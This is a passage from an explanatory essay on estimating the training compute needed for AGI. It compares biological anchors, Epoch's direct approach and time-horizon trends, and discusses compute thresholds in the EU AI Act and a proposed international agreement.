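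The lowest anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, this comes to 10^24 FLOP. The highest is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. Several anchors in between are based on a network that does about as much computation as a brain and an estimate of how much data it would need. In these, the amount of data grows as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. If running the system actually took 1,000 times less computation, training it would therefore take 1,000 × 1,000^0.8, or about 250,000, times less.

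Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve these requirements every two or three years, but she capped the total improvement at a few factors of ten, depending on the anchor. She chose the caps by judgement, and each one implies a floor on the computation required. She also moved some probability away from the smallest requirements, because if they were enough, somebody would probably have built such a system already. The absence of such a system is weak evidence when nobody knows the right method. Home computers powerful enough to play chess at Kasparov's level were on sale for years before anyone wrote a program that could do so on them.

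Tom Davidson built on Cotra's work in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His best guess was that training an AGI with 2022 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP, with wide uncertainty in both directions. He guessed that training a system able to do a fifth of the economy's mental work would take about 10,000 times less compute. The low end of his distribution again comes from comparisons with biology and from judgement.

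The research group Epoch tried to forecast without relying on biology. Its "direct approach" (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, uses information theory. Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts human text, the less evidence each token provides. If even a good judge cannot tell the difference over the length of a scientific paper, the model can presumably write scientific papers as well as people do.

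For example, a judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 99% sure needs ln 99, or about 4.6, units of evidence. For a perfect judge to need 10,000 tokens, each token must provide only 0.00046 units on average. By a scaling law that DeepMind fitted in 2022, text from its model Chinchilla, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, provides about 0.25 units per token. Under the same law, every tenfold reduction takes about three million times more training compute, so reaching 0.00046 would take about 4 × 10^41 FLOP. People are not perfect judges, and if we guess that a human judge needs 50 times as many tokens, the requirement falls by a factor of about 100 billion, to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

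The result is an upper bound, as Barnett and Besiroglu intended. It estimates how much compute would be enough if developers kept training the same kind of model in the same way. Less might be enough, since a model could write good papers without being indistinguishable from a person. Information theory gives no minimum here because it only converts a prediction error into a number of tokens, and the compute figure comes entirely from the scaling law.

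Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the distance to the minimum more directly in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They estimated that AI software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient after AI systems had taken over AI research, partly because people learn with far less computation than AI systems do and are probably not at the limit themselves. The top of that range is 10 billion times the bottom, which reflects how little anyone knows, and the estimate cannot replace a lower bound.

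### Moving the floor by a factor of 1,000

The table shows how many years pass before the largest training run is big enough to train an AGI, for different assumed floors. Suppose training an AGI would take 10^35 FLOP with today's algorithms, the largest run today uses 10^27, and better algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor of three each year until it reaches the floor.

| Floor on training compute | Largest run grows fourfold each year | Largest run doubles every two years |
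|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP (no improvement possible) | 13.3 years | 53 years |
| 10^32 FLOP | 8.3 years | 33 years |
| 10^29 FLOP | 7.4 years | 13 years |

If training runs grow quickly, lowering the floor from 10^32 to 10^29 FLOP brings the date forward by only 11 months. The largest run becomes big enough before the requirement falls to the new floor, so lowering the floor further would change nothing. If training runs grow slowly, the same change brings the date forward by 20 years. The floor therefore matters most when growth is slow, which is what a limit on compute would cause.

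### Forecasting from trends

Many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 rely less on an estimate of the compute that an AGI needs. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), relies heavily on time horizons, which the testing organisation METR measures. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. The group also considers coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) and how quickly AI companies' revenue is growing.

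Suppose AI systems can do 20-hour tasks and must be able to do 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work, before they can replace a researcher. That is a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings. Reaching that length would take a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and nearly four years if it doubles every seven months.

Extrapolating the trend in time horizons avoids the dispute over synapses, and forecasters can check the trend every few months. But they still have to decide what horizon is long enough, and a target ten times longer would add 13 to 23 months to the forecast. They also have to assume that the test tasks resemble real work and that the trend will continue, which depends on developers buying more compute every year. Revenue is a better sign that customers find the systems useful, but it also depends on prices and competition.

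These forecasts are about when the best systems, running on huge amounts of hardware, will be able to do a task. The minimum hardware needed for that task is a separate question, and it matters more to anyone who wants to limit compute.

### Setting a legal limit

The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* compares the problem to storing uranium, which engineers can do safely because they can calculate how much of it, in what arrangement, would start a chain reaction. The post imagines a similar function that would take a computer's design, speed, memory and running time and return whether it could support an AGI. It considers a single Commodore 64 almost certainly safe and one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers almost certainly not, but has no way to find the threshold between them. A legal limit on compute is safe only if nobody can build anything dangerous below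 it, and proving that would require a lower bound.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can also designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. This is a sensible way to deal with falling compute requirements, but it works only if officials notice the fall in time.

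If the training compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold each year, one that takes 10^25 FLOP now will take about 4 × 10^22 in five years. Sixteen RTX 4090 cards could do that much computation in a year at full speed. Real training runs don't reach full speed, so it might take 50 cards, which would fit in a garage.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes Aaron Scher, proposed a stricter limit in a 2025 draft of an international agreement. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 processors. To deal with falling computing requirements, it would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. It would need this restriction because 16 H100s, which would not have to be registered, do about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, sixteen times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to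 match a human brain.
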